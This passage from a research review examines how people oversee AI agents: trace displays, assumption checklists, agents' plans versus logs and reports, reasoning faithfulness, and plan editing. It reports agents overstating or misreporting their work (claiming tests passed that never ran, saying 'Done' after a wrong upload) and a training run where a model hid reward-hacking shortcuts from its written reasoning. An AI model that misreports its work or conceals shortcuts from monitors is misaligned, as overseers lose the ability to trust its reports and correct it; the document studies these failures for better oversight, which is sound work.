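These failure rates do not describe agents in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and participants had to supervise three at once. Newer models would probably find the youth price more often, but they would still have to assume where the family lives or ask.

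### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

In the second experiment, participants reviewed finished runs using one of three summaries, with the full trace still available. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. The runs came from AssistantBench, a collection of web research tasks, and used GPT-4o.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation format explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The specification format listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is a condition the answer must meet, such as that a train price is for a Friday. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

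| Summary | Wrong answers people judged correctly | Right answers people judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so each format differs from the next by only three judgments. Each format also had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been the easiest to find. The researchers treated the experiment as exploratory and used it to choose a design for the next one.

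Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a display can expose an error only if the error changes what the display shows. For the aquarium task, a flowchart might list the steps as finding the daily prices, finding the pass prices, multiplying by four and subtracting. These are the right steps, and the flowchart would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it.

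A list of assumptions lets people check an agent's work against something they already know instead of searching through it for problems. A parent who lives in Washington State can reject an answer as soon as they read "assumes you do not live in Washington State". To find the same problem in screenshots, they would have to notice an unticked box and realise that it affected the price. Comparing the agent's work with what they already knew also helped participants in Mercado's missions.

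The checklist could also show that the agent had failed to find something, which one participant said the other two formats were "entirely unable to reflect". However, it separated facts from the work that produced them. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some found the checklist confusing, and it took the longest to use.

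### Faster checking, but more confidence in missed errors

For the third experiment, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the supporting text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this interface and four with a version of the original Magentic-UI display. The agent used GPT-5, and half its answers in each set were wrong. Participants could also browse the web themselves.

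The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. For example, average confidence in missed errors rose by 1.18 points on a seven-point scale. Dividing by a pooled standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and the correction reduces this to 0.85. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

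| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small rise in accuracy came from right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the original interface. Participants saw 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 both times. The new interface may have helped them find the same number of errors faster, but it left them more confident about the ones they missed.

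The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it. A reader could therefore see a tick beside a requirement the agent had not met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks might raise confidence, but did not test a version without them. The assumptions had no ticks, and removing the ticks from the requirements would be an easy change to try.

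With 12 people, the experiment cannot show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. The interval includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. If the true effect were 0.18, a comparison of two separate groups would need almost 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The interval for time also includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence result is also based on only 11 missed errors per interface. It is a reason to measure confidence in larger studies, but it does not prove that checklists make people overconfident.

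The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the checklist, ticks, highlighting and links, because participants got them all together. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. Because they could browse freely, many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

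### Larger tests of trace displays

Two larger experiments found clearer benefits from redesigning the display, though the errors were easier to see. Yan and colleagues compared VibeTrace's diagrams with OpenCode's text logs. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded coding sessions, five with each display. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error occurred or what had caused it. Participants got 95% right with the diagrams and 76% with the logs. They took 44 seconds per question with the diagrams and 100 with the logs.

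This is a large improvement, but people who are asked where an error occurred already know that there is one. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red. In one example, a user finds three red icons and traces two of them to the agent's lack of permission to write files. VibeTrace would not have marked the guessed youth price in red, because no command failed. Diagrams like these should help people debug a run that has visibly gone wrong, but the experiment did not test whether they help people notice a mistake that causes no visible failure.

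The largest of these tests used school mathematics instead of agent runs. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people solutions of four to seven steps. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. Each person used one of four formats:

| Format | Error detection | Average time |
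|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling program code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Graph of values and operations | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The three redesigned formats also had coloured variables and a summary of the problem, so the advantage over ordinary text does not come from the layout alone. The researchers drew the solutions from a pool in which nine out of ten were wrong, whereas a person supervising a good agent sees mostly correct work and has less reason to stay alert.

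The graph did best in this experiment, whereas the flowchart did worst in Grunde-McLaughlin's, probably because the two diagrams contained different things. Each box in the mathematics graph held a value or an intermediate result, so a reader could see a wrong number and check it. The flowchart's boxes described actions, and the details that might be wrong were in a screenshot behind each box. For the aquarium task, a graph that displayed "youth ticket: estimated" beside the price might work much better than one that displayed "find youth price".

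### Who would write the assumptions?

Grunde-McLaughlin's team wrote the assumption lists by hand. A product would need software to write them, and the hardest assumptions to list are those the agent never recognised as choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can find such choices in an agent's record. The researchers collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to a decision the agent made, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They cut each session off just before the objection and asked a model to identify the decision the user needed to check.

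Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 when they read the original record. Two other models graded each answer by how closely it matched a description that people had reviewed. When software first organised the evidence into a graph of related actions, the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. The share of sessions in which a model cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third, averaged over three models working from the original record.

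An automatic list would therefore leave out many important choices, and readers might take a short list to mean that the agent had assumed little. Two of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants instead worried that a nearly empty list was missing details. The benchmark may also make the task look easier than it is, because its test cases come from decisions that users noticed and objected to. The residency assumption, for example, would not be a test case if nobody had spotted it.

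Software could more easily check a trace against the screen. Participants in *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web automation, asked for commentary on the agent's actions as they happened. The paper proposes warning the user when an agent's summary does not match the page. Such a warning could have revealed the missing item in the pizza order, because the text listed three items and the cart held two. The residency assumption would still have gone unnoticed, because a summary could quote the non-resident price exactly as the page displayed it.

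## How far an agent's own account matches its actions

An agent's summary is worth checking against the screen because the agent wrote it. In older automation, a designer chose what the display would show and instruments supplied the values. The meter on a water tank may be broken, or the wrong meter for the job, but its reading comes from the water. An agent built on a language model generates its plan, commentary and closing report the same way it generates its actions. If it mistakes a search through the test files for a test run, it may repeat the mistake in its report.

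The login job would leave four records:

| Record | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it acts | "I'll read the login code, add a check and run the tests." |
| Commentary | The agent, while it works | "Line 42 doesn't check for a missing user." |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | "Login is fixed and all tests pass." |
| Action log | The surrounding software, at each tool call | Read a file, edited it, ran the tests: 14 passed |

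Even the action log depends partly on the agent, which chooses the commands to run and how much of their output to keep. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and then reported "All clean." The line it kept shows that Biome ran but not whether it found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

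### Plans, logs and reports in 5,851 sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) compares these records in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The collection contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code.

A sentence such as "I'll update the handler" is hard to compare with a tool call. The researchers therefore sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work, and other. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agents' prose. This gave each session up to three sequences, the plan P, the log L and the report R, which they compared with three measures:

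- **Divergence** is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order: 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.
- **Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to: 1 − M / |L|, where M is the number of actions that a claim matches.
- **Repair** is how much better the report fits the plan than the log: LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

|P| is the number of steps in the plan, and likewise for the log and report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, ignoring any steps in between.

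Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits both and downloads a package, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the login code and ran the tests.

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, write, network |
| Report | write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", which is two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Of the five logged actions, the claim about the login code matches one edit and the claim about the tests matches none. The report covers one of five actions, so omission is 0.80. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.50. Repair is positive because the agent reported a planned test that it never ran.

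Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report from each session and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of the agent's actions that the model listed. The average score was 0.20 out of 1. In the example, a model that listed one write and one execute would score 0.29.

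Incomplete reports were the norm, even in sessions that went well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Agents also abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, but departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer would later change the code. Leaving a plan is often sensible, for example when the first file turns out not to contain the fault.

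In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, and 38.7% of reports fitted the plan better than the log. Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), meaning that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to move back towards those plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not take this as evidence of intent, because a model might have learned to tell coherent stories or might use the plan as an outline for its summary.

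### How much the formulas explain

Part of the link between divergence and repair comes from how the two are calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. Repair then cannot rise above zero. Higher scores become possible only as the agent departs from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the three sequences, but controlling for length does not remove this effect. They could estimate its size by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and repeating the calculation. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how strong the drift is.

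Omission is a limited measure for a simpler reason, because a short report must leave out most of a long job. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "Updated all twelve tests" would count as a reference to a single edit, and four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The figure of 9.4% therefore mainly reflects how short the reports were, and a report that listed every action would be useless as a summary.

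The researchers also tried to measure how often the log failed to support a claim. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. A human coder checked 99 of the model's judgments and accepted 36 of the claims, while the model had accepted 66. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

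This check of claims failed validation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich still report the rate it produced, 35.3% of claims unsupported, but draw no conclusion from it about how often agents make false claims. The extraction of plans passed its own validation, with an F1 of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75 they set in advance.

### Which omissions matter

A supervisor doesn't need to hear about every file search an agent runs, but does need to know about failed attempts and remaining risks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much of this information agents' reports convey. Their agents worked on 37 software problems in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risk. A model then turned facts from the records of this work into 4,799 questions on topics such as failures, progress, risks and decisions.

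| What the answering model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the same questions. A supervisor could therefore have got most of the missing information by asking, but only if they knew what to ask. In one job on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error when the user next visited from another device. The error affected sites with certain custom user accounts. The agent did not convey this in its progress reports, so a supervisor would have had no reason to ask about it.

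To check whether the gap came from questions about details that no supervisor needs, Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of the 4,799 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions that both labelled relevant, the scores were 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record, a gap nearly as large as for the whole set.

Often the agent had mentioned the subject of a missing fact without saying enough about it. Two people examined 195 of the missing facts, and their judgments imply that such cases made up 55% to 59% of the gap. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding only a mention of the subject to reports did not detectably change scores. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points compared with a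 mention alone, though the researchers knew the answers when they chose that evidence.

Reports can also improve without getting much longer: scores rose by about eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote reports at roughly their original length. All these scores come from models answering model-written questions, and questions drawn from the full record favour a reader who has it. The experiment shows what information is available in each format, but it does not test how much a busy person would notice.

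### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In a study by Yang and colleagues, one researcher annotated the claims in 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat and another verified the annotations. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or it went beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This is better evidence than the failed automatic check because people made the judgments, but it counts reports, not individual claims, so it cannot replace the 35.3% figure.

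The researchers also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, a user asked an agent to update a particular pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The sample includes only claims that users questioned, so it probably underrepresents errors with no visible consequences.

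Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few very long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

Automatic checking worked much better here than in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors to compare each claim with the preceding record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The instructions seem to matter as well as the model, although the researchers warn that their annotations may share some errors with the detector.

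### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an interface can show it as part of the commentary. This could help explain why an agent did something, which the action log doesn't record. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be clear and even end in the right answer without being faithful.

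Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry problem. If the model changes its answer to 4, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, but newer work has found related problems.

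An interface that shows only the final answer can lose information. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning but in none of its visible answers. Such measurements are uncertain. In the same paper, one automatic method classified the models' reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of cases and another in 82.6%.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and presents cases in which the reasoning omits important parts of a decision. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Agents on long jobs may often need to work things out in writing, so their reasoning could be more informative than an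 explanation of a simple answer, but these hint experiments do not test that.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents in a poker simulator where every decision had a known reference action. Wang examined separately whether an agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that decision. The problems were mainly in the step from reasoning to decision. An agent running on Claude Haiku misapplied its own stated rule in 13.9% of decisions, nearly always by playing too cautiously. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, the share fell to 6.8%. A supervisor who compared only the stated decision with the action could miss these errors, because the two would match.

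A developer might hope to improve an agent's behaviour by penalising bad intentions in its written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

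Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have seen fewer of them even if the model had taken shortcuts just as often as before.

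In a similar run where the penalty could not respond to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training agents to produce commentary that users like might create similar pressure, but these runs did not test that.

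Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes reveals a problem that nothing else does. If an agent admits to a shortcut, that is a good reason to investigate, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the agent took none.

### Linking claims to logged actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan and the log alongside the report, and treating claims about actions differently from claims about outcomes. An interface can link a claim about an action, such as "I edited the login code", to the tool call that performed it. A claim about an outcome, such as "login works", needs a link to the action that verified it. If the log contains no such action, the interface should mark the claim as unverified.

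The cases below come from the two studies of SWE-chat reports. The last column suggests what an interface could display.

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran a test. | No test run found |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent inspected an automated test run and some files but never created a pull request. | No matching action found |
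| A plugin should "start normally". | A separate startup test passed with a stand-in for the real program. | Passed with a stand-in; real startup not tested |
| The live service is "deployed and healthy". | The health check covered an older version of the code. | Check applies to an earlier version |

Finding the mismatch in the first two cases only requires searching the log for a missing action. The plugin and live-service cases are harder because the log contains a successful check, and software that linked the claim to that check would make the report look better supported than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent claiming success should also state which version the claim covers, the conditions of the check and anything that remains unverified.

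The surrounding software should create the links, since an agent that misreads a test result may also attach the wrong evidence. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes collecting some of the necessary information before a command runs. The software blocks the command until the agent declares what kind of action it is taking. A reviewer could then compare the declaration with the command and its result. The declaration is still the agent's own account, but the agent makes it before knowing the outcome.

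Links cannot show what the agent left out of its report, because an omitted action has no claim to attach a link to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest also showing planned steps with no matching action and actions that were not in any plan. Software could list failed commands and irreversible actions from the log, even if the agent doesn't mention them. Commands such as forced uploads and recursive deletions made up only 0.3% of the tool calls in SWE-chat, so the list of irreversible actions would usually be short.

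A risk the agent noticed while reading code, like the Django password error, would not appear on either list. Asking the agent about remaining risks is sensible but does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues' agents had been through that stage by the end of their work. Even in the 30 jobs where the repair passed hidden tests, the rate of correct answers was still 35 points lower with the reports than with the full record.

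Researchers have not yet tested whether linked claims improve people's decisions. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment may have made people more confident about errors they missed, and a link could have the same effect if readers treat its presence as proof. Showing the relevant line of output beside the claim would at least let them judge the evidence without opening the log.

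## Steering an agent before and during a task

Linking claims to logged actions helps people find mistakes after an agent has made them. People can also steer the agent before or during a task, when corrections should take less effort. Intervening early helps only if the agent acts on the correction and the person's idea is better than the agent's. Experiments have found cases where the agent did not act on the correction and cases where the person's idea was not better.

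### Standing instructions

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could steer an agent before typing a request by writing instructions for every job. These could explain how a project is organised, for example, or rule out certain code libraries. One developer called the file of basic instructions "the most important asset" and revised it constantly.

The agent has to apply these instructions to situations their author did not foresee, perhaps hours into a job, and it sometimes fails to. One participant said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes tries "to go on a tangent". Written instructions only influence the model, but settings, which the next section covers, can make the surrounding software block an action.

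Many of the developers made little use of standing instructions and steered mainly through individual prompts. Some kept the default settings, and one worked with an agent that another team had configured. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show what experienced users were trying at the time, but not how well it worked.

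Instructions can also come from earlier tasks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the Microsoft research agent whose display an earlier section discussed. After a task, a language model can turn the record, including the user's messages, into a plan that the user can edit and run again. An employee who often books the same shuttle to work would not have to explain the pick-up point twice. Mozannar and colleagues did not test this feature with users.

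### Editing a plan before the work starts

If a request seems unclear, Magentic-UI first asks a clarifying question. It then drafts a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as a web browsing or code writing component. It runs the plan only after the user accepts it. Before then, an employee booking a shuttle, for example, can correct the booking link in the plan, type a change in the chat or ask for a new draft.

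A coordinating model, the Orchestrator, then works through the steps. In each round it checks whether the plan still makes sense and whether the current step is finished, and writes the next instruction. If the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one for the user to accept.

Editing an agent's plan lets users add knowledge that their request left out. Suppose someone asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request was clear, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, and can change the step to look there instead. The plan's steps are in plain language, so both the user and the model can read them. A Python program could express more complicated procedures, but fewer users could correct it.

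*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document that a scientist and an agent both work in. The document shows who is responsible for each step and how far the work has progressed. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Magentic-UI's agent can hand steps to the person partway through a task and replan after the planning stage, but Cocoa's agent does not. Cocoa's users therefore have to decide in advance which steps need them.

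Dhanorkar's participants planned in similar ways in ordinary coding tools. They drafted plans with the agent, split jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. Knowing how much to specify was difficult. One participant gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. Given only a high-level plan, the agent might write a program for exactly that trip, when the developer wanted to be able to adjust the length of the stop.

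Several participants also relied on the plan to tell them what the agent had done, and looked at it instead of the work. Agents often depart from their plans, as the SWE-chat sessions showed, so users who approve a plan still have reason to check the work.

### When involvement helped and when it did harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves an agent's results. In the study, 248 online participants used an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. They were in four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could approve, correct or replace each of its actions. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

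| Task | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

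The averages do not differ significantly, but individual tasks showed opposite effects. In the currency task, the agent had to make two separate trades, but its plan put both in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one trade never happened. Only people who could edit the plan ever succeeded, and they rarely fixed it. For the Japan trip, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Control over actions helped because people could choose a different itinerary.

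The plan for the alarms was also correct, and letting people edit it made the result worse. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans, as rated by the researchers. It also increased the mental demand, time pressure and frustration that participants reported.

Plausible plans misled people as well. Among participants who could not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, but it never did. Participants trusted the credit card and repair plans as much or more, although these also had flaws. That trust was sometimes justified. The credit card plan scored 3 out of 5 for quality, yet the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without help. Being able to edit plans did not make people better at judging them.

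GPT-3.5 Turbo is much weaker than today's models. A stronger agent would make fewer planning errors, so users might have fewer bad plans to fix and might more often make a good plan worse.

### Changing part of a plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan editor that draws the plan as a graph, with boxes for subtasks and arrows for the results passed between them. In the standard version, users could comment on the whole plan, which a model then rewrote, or add, change and delete boxes by hand. The extended version also let them comment on selected boxes, and merge or split boxes by hand or with the model's help.

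Thirteen people from one research lab used each version for four questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. They started with a plan that could contain errors, and had to revise it and find the answer.

| Measure | Standard controls | Extended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of direct edits, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
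| Average number of editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The percentages correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 52. Zeyu He and colleagues had expected the extended controls to produce better plans. Because they had so few participants, they reported descriptive figures rather than relying on significance tests, and the lower score may be due to chance. The extra controls made editing feel easier but did not visibly improve the result. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and participants checked results less carefully as they tired.

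A second test, without human participants, suggests that comments on part of a plan can cause problems. The researchers damaged correct plans and gave a model written instructions for repairing them. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84.0% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, the rest of the plan stayed intact, as a user would want, but the success rate was only 54.5%. The rate rose to 65.7% when the model could read the full plan but still rewrote only the selection.

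DirectGPT's users, by contrast, benefited when the software changed only the phrase they had selected. Steps in a plan depend on one another more than most phrases do, so changing one can require changes elsewhere. However, participants editing plans saw rewriting the whole plan as easy but risky, like "rolling a dice". They usually combined methods, using comments for broad changes and manual edits for details.

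### Answering the agent's questions

Magentic-UI's Orchestrator can assign a step to the user much as it assigns one to the web browser component. According to a short written description, it should ask the user when the task needs clarifying or the agent is stuck, but try the other components first. The user types an answer, which the agent must work into the remaining steps. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when best to ask.

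They also tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web research, calculation and reading files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own, and 51.9% when a language model played the user and had a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

The simulated user did more than answer the agent's few questions. It also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of the tasks. Those answers alone could account for most of the gain. Another simulated user had no solution plans but ran on a stronger model than the agent, and with its help the agent scored 42.6%.

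Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 people doing the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks described earlier. The tasks and a quotation match those in Grunde-McLaughlin's first experiment, so the two papers probably describe the same sessions. Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task left details unspecified. One wanted it to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. Two preferred to answer several questions at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly.

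A rule about when to ask for help has no effect if the agent doesn't recognise that it has a choice to make, as often happened with the aquarium family's state of residence.

### Interrupting a running agent

Magentic-UI users can pause the agent at any time and type a correction. The agent must then revise its planned steps, keep the results that are still valid and carry on. Ten of the 12 participants changed the plan during a run, with mixed success. Three complained that the agent did not take up their changes, and one felt it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

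Dhanorkar's participants had similar trouble with coding agents. Two described corrections during a run as inefficient and unreliable, and one of them would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent had built up so much context that it started doing things nobody had asked for.

Even after a successful correction, developers felt they had to review all the code again, because an agent that fixes one part of a program may change others. Most of them rarely watched the agent closely as it worked, perhaps because they had already split the work into tasks small enough to check at the end.

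### Taking over the browser or editor

Sometimes it is easier for a user to do a step than to explain it to the agent. Magentic-UI's page contains the browser that the agent controls, so the employee booking a shuttle can click a different seat. The agent gives up control at once, and the user sees a notice to tell the agent about any changes. When the user sends a message to resume, the agent has to continue from the current state of the page. If its only information is that a different seat is selected, it may be unable to determine whether the change was deliberate.

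The same problem arises in a code editor, where a developer takes over by changing the files directly. An agent that relies on the version it last read could overwrite the developer's work. Hybrid Computer Use guards against a similar mistake by checking whether the screen has changed before it allows a click.

Participants took over Magentic-UI's browser to get past delays and correct errors, for example when the agent searched for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. Some wanted to make a choice themselves. Taking over did not always help. Two people could not get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, even when they tried to solve it themselves.

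Takeover also lets people enter passwords and payment details without giving them to the agent. Magentic-UI uses a browser that is separate from the user's own and has none of the user's saved logins. This limits what a misled agent can reach, but the user has to log in again. Two participants wanted the agent to know their passwords for convenience, while two others wanted full control over such information.

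### Going back to an earlier step

Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to correct a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. Yan and colleagues found the same need in interviews with 12 regular users of coding agents. These users could either let the agent continue and risk an error spreading, or start again and lose good work. Johnson's robot operators had faced the same choice when they could only abort a script.

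VibeTrace, the trace viewer that Yan and colleagues built, lets a user select any earlier action and fork the run there. The new branch keeps the history up to the fork, and the user adds an instruction. The agent then has to continue as if the later steps had not happened. The old branch stays on screen in grey so the user can compare the two.

One user was building a web application that suggests meals. The agent discussed the features with the user but chose a visual style without asking. The user forked the run just before development began, which preserved the agreed features. The user then told the agent to settle the design first, and the agent asked several questions about style and built a version closer to what the user wanted. VibeTrace turned this correction into a reusable instruction to confirm the design before building, which the agent followed in a similar project later.

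This works only if the user forks the run at the right step. Here, the fork had to come after the discussion of features, to keep that useful work, but before the agent chose a style, so that the choice wouldn't remain in the run's history. Forking also can't recall an email or a payment that the first branch sent (see the next section).

There is little evidence yet on how well forking works. The 20-person test reported earlier measured how well people read traces, not how well they steered. Another test used software problems and simulated feedback. When an attempt failed, the software forked the run and added a stock hint to find the root cause and make a minimal fix. VibeTrace distilled instructions from 30 problems, including these retries, and the researchers then tested the agent on 20 new problems. With the instructions, the agent solved 68% of them at 15.5% lower cost, compared with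 65% without. The gain is less than one extra problem per set of 20, and the test did not compare forking with restarting or with a typed correction.

### When to interrupt

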